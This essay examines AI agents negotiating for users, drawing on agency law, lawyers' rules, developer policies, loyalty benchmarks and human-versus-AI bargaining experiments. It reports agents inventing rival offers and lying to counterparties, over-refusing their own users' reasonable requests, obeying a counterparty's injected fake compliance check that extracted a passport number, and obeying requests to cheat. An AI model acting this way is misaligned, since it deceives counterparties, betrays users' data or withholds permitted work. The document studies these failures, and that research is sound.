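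When the harm is grave, the agent should refuse even if the user insists, and it should say that it is refusing. It shouldn't pretend that the supplier had no night slots left. Nor should it secretly bargain badly on purpose, because that deceives the user, who has to be able to trust it.

None of this protects the neighbour from an owner who hears about her and says "go ahead". The middle position lets him proceed unless her loss counts as serious, and loyalty gives no basis for deciding whether it does. If a developer with tens of millions of users set that threshold, its choices about which lawful contracts its agents would refuse would work much like laws nobody had voted for. That is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden deals short and to publish it.

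### Agency law as a model

Agency law already limits the loyalty an agent owes. Under the Restatement, an agent must stay within its authority and obey "all lawful instructions", so a human agent need not commit fraud when a client asks. An agent can also give up its authority by telling the principal, which is roughly what an AI agent does when it declines a task. But if a contract is lawful and the agent keeps acting for the principal, the duty of loyalty favours deal B.

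Agency law fits AI badly, partly because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011), who wrote a textbook on the subject, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. An agent's duties therefore don't bind the software, and somebody else has to make sure it behaves as if they did.

The usual penalties don't work on software either. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a person tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document, and the agent spends $150. A human agent who went beyond his authority would owe the extra $50. An AI agent has no money, so the user or the developer has to pay.

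Desai and Riedl also suggest a different use for the law in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They treat it as a specification of harms to avoid, and leave engineers to prevent those harms by whatever means suit software. For example, a $100 cap in the payment system would stop the overspending more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit. This approach works well for harms that somebody has thought of. An engineer could also block night deliveries, but agency law is mainly about the principal, the agent and the people they deal with, so it gives nobody a reason to include harm to the neighbour in the specification.

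Conflicts of interest are also harder to define for AI. A human agent who represents both buyer and seller must disclose this to both and treat them fairly. Two copies of the same AI model can bargain against each other while one company runs both and stores both users' limits. It isn't obvious whether the law should treat the copies as one agent or two. If the disclosure rule is meant to warn people that their adviser also works for the other side, the company should probably tell both users that it runs both copies.

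### Lawyers' duties to the other side

Lawyers owe loyalty to a client but also have explicit duties to other people, so their rules are in some ways a better model. Most American states follow some form of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone other than the client. The official commentary says that estimates of value and statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count as statements of fact. A lawyer for the car's buyer could therefore say that his client won't go above $12,500 when the true limit is $14,000, but couldn't invent another seller.

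The rules for lawyers are close to the middle position. A lawyer may not help a client commit a crime or fraud, may reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. The client decides whether to accept a settlement, but the lawyer may raise moral as well as legal considerations.

Of the rules for lawyers, the tolerance for bluffing is the least suited to AI agents. It relies on a convention that experienced negotiators know, so another lawyer will discount what she hears. The gardener may not know it, and may take a computer's statement as fact. AI agents don't need to bluff, because they can decline to discuss the limit. Li and Shi advise agents to keep such refusals general, since "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is something to hide. A stricter rule than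 the one for lawyers would therefore probably do users little harm.

The word "knowingly" is also difficult to apply to language models. A lawyer who misremembers an earlier offer hasn't broken the rule. Models make this kind of mistake too, and it is hard to establish what they know. A more useful test for the counterparty would be whether the statement was false and whether the agent had the correct information in its context.

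The rules on outsiders are too weak to help the neighbour, because losing sleep falls far short of certain death or serious injury. A lawyer who drafted the contract for night deliveries would have done nothing wrong. He might still informally suggest day deliveries, because he has to live in the same town. An agent won't do this unless its developer or user makes it.

Finally, lawyers need a licence and can lose it. Anthropic's researchers also compare AI agents with brokers and advisers, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, as well as a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Both would mainly benefit the user, but an examiner could also check whether the agent lies to the other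 side.

### Developers' rules and the reported work on norms

Developers' written rules lean towards the middle position. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be honest with everyone it deals with and should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, agents should treat messages from outside parties as information, not orders, and should limit the unintended side effects of their work. These rules are too general to settle whether $10 a week is too much for the shop's agent to give up for a neighbour, and a model that has learned them may not follow them in a negotiation.

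Anthropic may be developing something more specific, which it calls "negotiating norms", for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported in October 2026 that the company had consulted law firms. Two people familiar with its thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes, according to a summary in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*. Anthropic declined to comment. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes questions under discussion, so the company may never adopt any of these ideas.

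One question is how often an agent should consult its user. For the shop, the answer could decide whether the owner ever hears about the neighbour. Another question is how far an agent should trust other AI systems. An agent that trusts too easily will believe invented rival offers, while one that is too suspicious will reject good deals from honest counterparties.

Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. The document could help the counterparty, who needs to know whether an agent that offers $12,500 can commit its user to pay. Under the Restatement, an agent can bind its principal when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority. A signed document would make that authority harder to dispute. It would have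 to leave out the user's private limit, or the agent would reveal that limit at the start of every negotiation.

The reported questions concern the user and the counterparty, but a signed document could also help outsiders if the user were willing to make a promise that protects them. If the shop's mandate ruled out deliveries before six in the morning, and the shop made that part public, the neighbour could check whether the shop's agent had kept to it.

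### How researchers test loyalty

Two benchmarks test whether agents are loyal to their users. In PrincipalBench, Li and Shi look for six kinds of failure:

- The agent reveals a secret.
- It gives in under pressure.
- It hints that its user is in a hurry or keen to make a deal.
- It puts a secret or a concession into a document that it drafts.
- It mishandles other people's confidential information.
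- It refuses a reasonable request from its own user.

Nine of the 13 tested models failed in less than 20% of cases. Three, including GPT-5 at 71%, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused too much. A model that refused everything would never leak a secret, so it would get a perfect score for loyalty on a test that measured only leaks.

Li and Shi then wrote loyalty instructions that told agents to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger. These cut the failure rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, from 25% to 12%, but the models that refused too much either did not improve or got worse. Some agents also began to treat their own users as strangers. In 12 cases designed to reveal this problem, the agent wrongly refused its user in nine. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to three. An instruction to watch for harm to outsiders could easily cause similar mistakes,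 so a developer should test the agent on harmless contracts as well as harmful ones.

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench takes five duties from agency law and has software check the record of each negotiation for breaches.

| Duty | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent agrees to terms worse than its user's current limit |
| Obedience | It accepts an offer or shares a protected document when it should have asked first |
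| Confidentiality | It reveals the limit, a sensitive fact or a weakness in its user's position |
| Candour | It asks its user to approve an amount that the counterparty hasn't offered |
| Diligence | It doesn't appeal to someone more senior when a company stonewalls |

An agent succeeds if it gets the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching any of the first three duties. Liu reports the other two duties separately. Success rates for the 17 open models ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for a simple rule-following program that Liu wrote with some inside knowledge of the test. Of the deals the models made, 48% breached at least one of the first three duties.

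Many agents also obeyed commands that the counterparty had slipped into its messages. In one case, the counterparty disguised a request for a customer's passport number and home address as an automated compliance check, and the agent supplied both. Liu didn't test the leading commercial models and ran the tested models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so today's best agents may do considerably better. Even so, the fact that an agent made a deal doesn't prove that it represented its user faithfully.

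Neither benchmark scores harm to other people in general. The failure rate that Li and Shi call "harm" measures failures to serve the user properly, and only its item on other people's confidential information concerns outsiders. Liu defines candour to include making no false claims on the user's behalf, and has built a check for false claims to the counterparty, but the published results don't use it. An agent could therefore invent a rival offer and still get full marks. It could also get full marks for signing deal B.

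Liu's test would be fairly easy to extend. Its agents can already ask their users questions during a negotiation, so a new scenario could offer the best price on terms that would keep a neighbour awake. The software could then record whether the agent told its user about the neighbour before accepting.

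## How AI agents compare with human negotiators

An AI agent that sometimes leaks its user's limit may still serve her better than a human negotiator would, because people leak secrets too. To find out, we have to compare the two directly. Researchers have made three kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse.

If a woman uses an AI agent to sell her car, the deal may differ from one she would negotiate herself for three reasons. The agent may get a better or worse price than she would in the same negotiation, or be more or less honest with the buyer. She may set different terms when briefing an agent than when talking to the buyer herself. The buyer may also be less generous to her AI than he would be to her. These effects can offset each other, so an agent that bargains better than she does could still get her a lower price if buyers feel no guilt about bargaining hard with a machine.

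### People and AI agents in the same game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play a chip-trading game much like the one in which Zhu, Thain and colleagues tested AI delegates. The 216 human players again traded in groups of three for real money. Each began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, and each player had private values for the other colours, ranging from 10 cents to $1 a chip.

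The researchers then dealt the same chips and values to groups of three AI agents, which ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from May 2024. They also tested a purpose-built program that narrowed down the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The results with three colours were as follows.

| Players | Share of the possible joint gain | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer | Chips offered per chip requested, in accepted offers |
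|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Purpose-built program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o gained about the same in total, and the small difference could be due to chance. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered, and other people often turned them down. GPT-4o, by contrast, offered more chips than it asked for and kept little of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Some of the models' proposals would have lost the proposer money, although their instructions prohibited such offers.

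Users face a risk that doesn't show up in the similar totals. Every agent in a GPT-4o group was generous, so what one gave away, another received. No group mixed people with AI agents, and a GPT-4o agent trading with two people might have given away just as much and got less back. The program's success may also depend on its opponents, since it played against copies of itself that accepted any offer that left them better off. People might have refused more of its demands.

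Qian and colleagues describe the human offers as consistent with fairness norms, but swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't mean sharing the surplus equally. Suppose one player values red chips at 20 cents and blue ones at 80 cents, while another values them at 50 and 60 cents. If the first player swaps five red chips for five blue ones, he gains $3 and the other player loses 50 cents. The players didn't know each other's values, so they couldn't check how a trade split the surplus. Counting chips was probably their best test of fairness, but they may also have offered equal numbers to avoid being refused. When the researchers asked about strategy, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit and only 56 mentioned collaboration.

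*PieArena* put people and AI agents on opposite sides of a negotiation. At the end of a negotiation course at an American business school, students sold a property to GPT-5 through a chat window. In the 68 completed deals in the main analysis, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus. A buyer's agent that took the same share in the used car example would pay about $12,800, leaving the seller about $800 of the $2,000 surplus.

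The 60.3% is hard to interpret because the students always played the seller, so we don't know how much of the surplus a human buyer would have taken. It may also reflect students bargaining differently because their opponent was an AI, as well as the AI's skill. In a separate seven-issue negotiation over a job offer, the students could play either side and had just been coached on that kind of problem. They took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 completed deals, too small a lead to rule out chance.

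Another exercise compared 23 pairs of students with pairs of identical models, so students negotiated only with students and each model only with itself. The student pairs created an average joint surplus of 0.874 on a normalised scale. GPT-5 scored significantly higher, at 0.960, but Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.754) scored significantly lower. Opus had got clearly better prices than Haiku in Project Deal, so outperforming a weaker model is little evidence of how a model compares with people.

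The software around a model matters too. When the researchers added steps that made each agent track what the other side wanted and plan every round, Opus's score rose to 0.903 and none of the models did significantly worse than the students.

### Honesty, timing and tactics

*PieArena* also checked the models for lies, arithmetic errors and deals worse than their fallback. In negotiations between models, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Grok 4 about 11%. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in those over price alone. The researchers suggest that a seller who can argue only about price relies on claims that nobody can check, such as a quote from someone else.

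The researchers estimate that an agent that always lied would take only about 3 percentage points more of the surplus than one that never lied, or about $65 in the used car example. This roughly agrees with Pan and colleagues, who found almost no link between misconduct and payout. But these rates come from models bargaining with models, so they don't show whether the AI agents were less honest than the students.

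*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes human data on one kind of lie. In the negotiation it studied, the seller of a house would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The human results came from an existing dataset, and four small OpenAI models each bargained against themselves 100 times.

A language model labelled the tactics on both sides, and three people checked a sample of the labels. Invented alternatives, such as a rival offer that didn't exist, appeared 7% of the time with o4-mini, 5% with GPT-4.1-nano and 3% with people. The other two models invented them less often than people did. At least for these models, this is weak evidence that AI agents lie more than human negotiators. The difference was larger for attentive listening and questions about the other side's concerns, which made up 30% of human tactics but less than 5%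 of any model's.

People typically settled at $230,000, which split the $10,000 surplus equally. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. As sellers, three of the four models often revealed early the lowest price they could accept, despite instructions not to.

Market prices, rather than a preference for equal shares, may explain the price the human negotiators reached. Both sides knew what similar houses nearby had sold for. In the version that Shah and colleagues print, a house of 1,715 square feet sold for $213,300 and one of 1,875 square feet for $233,600. This house, at 1,846 square feet, would then be worth about $229,900. The human negotiators could have arrived at $230,000 from these figures alone, if they saw them.

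To study the timing of concessions, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer on turn x. The offers move around the level d, b sets how far they move, a sets how quickly, and c sets when. They move fastest over a stretch of about 1.32 / |a| turns, so in a negotiation of T turns the researchers define rigidity as

1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

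A negotiator who makes most of her concessions within two turns of a ten-turn negotiation scores 0.8, while one who concedes steadily scores about 0. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini buyers scored 0.008. The score measures the timing of concessions, so GPT-4.1-mini's low score does not mean it bargained weakly. Its buyers typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept.

The researchers also changed how much leverage each side had. In one version, the buyer had young children, needed a house quickly and had found no other. Leverage had little consistent effect on the models' prices. GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six versions when it had information about the house and the local market, whichever side was stronger. Shah and colleagues conclude that models adapt to such situations less well than people, but they report no human results for these versions,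 so people might also have ignored some of the differences.

### People who act through an agent

Using an agent can change the outcome of a negotiation even when the agent bargains exactly as its user would, if the user decides differently when she has to give instructions. *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017) tested this with 145 people who received unfair offers. A proposer divided 20 lottery tickets and offered participants only two or three. They believed the proposer was another person, but it was a computer script.

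Every participant played both the ultimatum game, where the proposer lost his tickets if his offer was refused, and the impunity game, where he kept them and a refusal was only a protest. Some participants answered the offer directly. Others filled in a form beforehand to instruct a computer agent which offers to accept, and a third group gave the same kind of instructions to a human representative.

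Across the two games, people accepted 53% of the unfair offers when they answered directly, 37% through a computer agent and 38% through a human representative. Both kinds of representative had about the same effect, so the computer doesn't seem to have been the cause. Instead, de Melo and colleagues think the cause was the form people filled in to instruct their representative. Someone who has just received an offer of three tickets may reason that three are better than none. Someone filling in the form has to choose the point at which offers become acceptable, and three tickets look stingy next to ten. That person also needs a rule to keep the answers consistent, and can use fairness as that rule.

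de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented*, tested this explanation by having some people decide in advance without any agent. They also accepted fewer unfair offers than people who answered directly. This counts against a rival prediction that an agent makes people less fair by putting distance between them and the other side.

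Refusing a bad offer is partly a way of standing up for oneself, so it is weak evidence of concern for others. De Melo and colleagues also found that participants offered more through an agent than directly when they were the proposers. This is better evidence, partly because one of the two games was the impunity game, in which a refusal does not reduce the proposer's share.

Whether users benefit is less clear. In a negotiation over several issues with a counterparty that kept making unfair offers, people who acted through an agent reached fewer agreements. Refusing those offers might help users later if counterparties learned to make better ones, but someone who sells only one car would not get that benefit. De Melo and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Grosz and others that found a less generous effect, in which people programmed their agents to be more demanding than they were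 in person.

In a much larger set of experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that delegating to a machine can make people less honest (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three quarters when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and between 12% and 16% when they set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

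The interface explains part of the difference between these results and de Melo's. People who write rules have to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, while people who move a dial towards profit never have to say how the machine should make it. De Melo's form was like the explicit rules, because it made people respond to each possible outcome.

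But the interface can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote explicit rules were still less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves. The tasks also differ. An unfair division of tickets has a visible victim, who in de Melo's responder experiments was the person filling in the form. A false die roll costs money only to the experimenters, who can't refuse the report and whom participants may hardly think of as people. Deciding in advance may therefore make users pay more attention to fairness between the two sides without helping anyone outside the deal. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved a deal that affected someone outside it.

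It would matter for how companies design a briefing. "Get me the cheapest delivery contract" works like the dial, since the shop's owner can benefit from night deliveries without deciding to wake anyone. If a form included the question "May lorries unload before six in the morning if people live next door?", he would have to decide, though he might still say yes.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with AI models that received instructions in ordinary language. People asked both to cheat about equally often, but the AI models were much more likely to obey when asked to cheat outright. A human estate agent may refuse to invent a rival bidder because he finds it shameful or fears losing his licence. If an AI agent does as it is told, the counterparty loses that protection, even though the user is no less honest than before.

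### People who face an AI

People may bargain differently with an AI agent because they are not facing another person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this in March 2026 with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Some bargained with each other and the rest with GPT-5.4.

In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. Player 1 made an offer. If player 2 refused, she made a counteroffer, and if player 1 refused that, he made a final offer. Each refusal reduced a point to 60% of its previous value for player 1 and 40% for player 2.

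If both cared only about points, player 1 would open by offering 16. In the final stage he could claim all 100, which would by then be worth 36 to him (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). One stage earlier, player 2 could get his agreement by giving him 60 points, also worth 36, and keep 40. Those 40 would be worth 16 to her (40 × 0.4), so she would accept 16 at the start.

People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people and 9 of 130 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers.

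The AI in that comparison had nobody behind it, whereas a real negotiating agent has a user. Fu and colleagues therefore added a version in which the AI's points could become another participant's pay. The effect depended on what the human player had to decide:

| | Facing a person | Facing an AI | Facing an AI whose points could benefit a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
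| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |

People refused 18 low offers from the AI when nobody else could benefit, but only 3 when somebody could. However, they offered the AI no more in the second case than in the first. The researchers suggest that people making offers as player 1 were tempted to use their strong position, while people responding as player 2 could see that a refusal might hurt somebody.

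A less flattering explanation is also possible: people considered the person behind the AI only when doing so didn't reduce their own earnings. Accepting 40 points was nearly always the profitable choice for player 2, so she could earn more while being kind to the other participant. Player 1, however, would have lost points by making a larger opening offer.

The result needs some caution. Each of the 26 people in a group answered only about five opening offers, so a few stubborn participants could account for many of the 18 refusals. The researchers also told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, leaving them to infer that the AI's points could go to somebody else. Most understood the rule, but any who thought they would be paid their own opponent's points had a selfish reason to accept.

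For a user, the lower offers matter more than the extra acceptances. If the gardener used an AI agent to quote for jobs, homeowners might offer him a little less than they would in person, even though he would be the one losing money. His agent could remind them that it was negotiating for a person. An indirect hint of this did not raise offers in the Osaka experiment, but giving his name and saying plainly that it represents him might work better.

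GPT-5.4 also refused about 18% of people's offers below 50 points. In 40 of its 41 refusals, it then proposed a division worth less to it than the offer it had refused. For example, if it refused 30 points and then proposed to keep 42, those 42 would be worth only about 17 after the delay. People did much the same when they refused. This behavior may reflect a fairness norm or a failure to account for the value lost to delay, but either way it would lose a user money in that round.

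Experiments with other games give mixed results. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Borthakur and others in which people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. In Osaka there was no such difference overall, perhaps because an offer of 40 isn't very unfair. In the last five rounds, people were more likely to refuse a low offer from a person than one from the AI. They may have come to see the person's low offers as deliberate, but not the AI's.

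The review also describes an experiment by Chen and Huang in a more practical setting, in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers. Liang and Xu's AI buyers also struggled with uncertain demand, so both people and AI can have this difficulty.

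### What people consider appropriate

People may treat an AI agent differently because they apply different standards to it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, published in January 2026, surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about decisions that a model makes for someone. Participants rated how appropriate each decision was, from −1 to 1, and earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one. The bonus rewarded them for judging what other people think instead of stating their own opinion.

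In the dictator game, participants rated an equal split of £10 the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a model made it. But they rated 8 of the 11 possible splits lower when a model made them, including the equal split, so they weren't objecting only to models giving too little. Some may have thought that a person shouldn't leave such a decision to a model. The disapproval was mild, since the largest difference was about 0.2, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale.

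In the ultimatum game, participants considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer was at least 60% of the money. There was no clear difference for low offers, which gives little support to the idea that people feel entitled to punish an AI agent for greed. Participants may have been suspicious of a machine that gives away more than half of its user's money.

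People may not behave according to the standards they state in a survey. Participants accepted a model's right to refuse, but people in Osaka still offered less to an AI that could refuse them.

### Newer models and absent third parties

Students' wins over older agents don't show how people would do against current ones. *PieArena* found that GPT-4.1 created significantly less joint surplus than the students, while GPT-5 created significantly more. Arithmetic accuracy improved even faster, from 5.4% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-5.2. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested a narrower range of models, four small ones from one company.

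Better arithmetic doesn't seem to bring more honesty, since GPT-5.2 had perfect arithmetic but one of the higher lie rates. A single model can also behave very differently in different set-ups. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, about 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's offers swapped one chip for one chip. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' version, delegates running on the same model proposed larger and less symmetrical trades. Any comparison with people therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested.

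None of these studies gave people and AI agents the same deals to negotiate and compared what an absent third party lost. The student negotiations and the house sale affected only the two sides. The Osaka game also affected a participant who might receive the AI's points, but she was more like the AI's user than like a neighbour, because she gained whenever the AI did. We therefore can't say whether an AI agent would be more or less likely than a human purchasing manager to sign deal B.

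The chip game could provide a first answer without a new experiment. As with Zhu, Thain and colleagues' data, the researchers could calculate how each trade changed what the third player could still gain. The human and AI groups started with identical chips and values, so they would be easy to compare. GPT-4o often committed its chips early and so missed better trades later. Committing them early may also have reduced what the third player could gain.

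That would measure missed opportunities. To measure losses, researchers could give AI agents the roles of firms and buyers in Bartling, Weber and Yao's market, where trading a cheap product takes money from somebody outside the trade. Human results exist for Switzerland and China. The agents' users would have to be real people who kept the profits, and the third parties real people who bore the losses. Otherwise the agents would face an easier choice than the human traders did.
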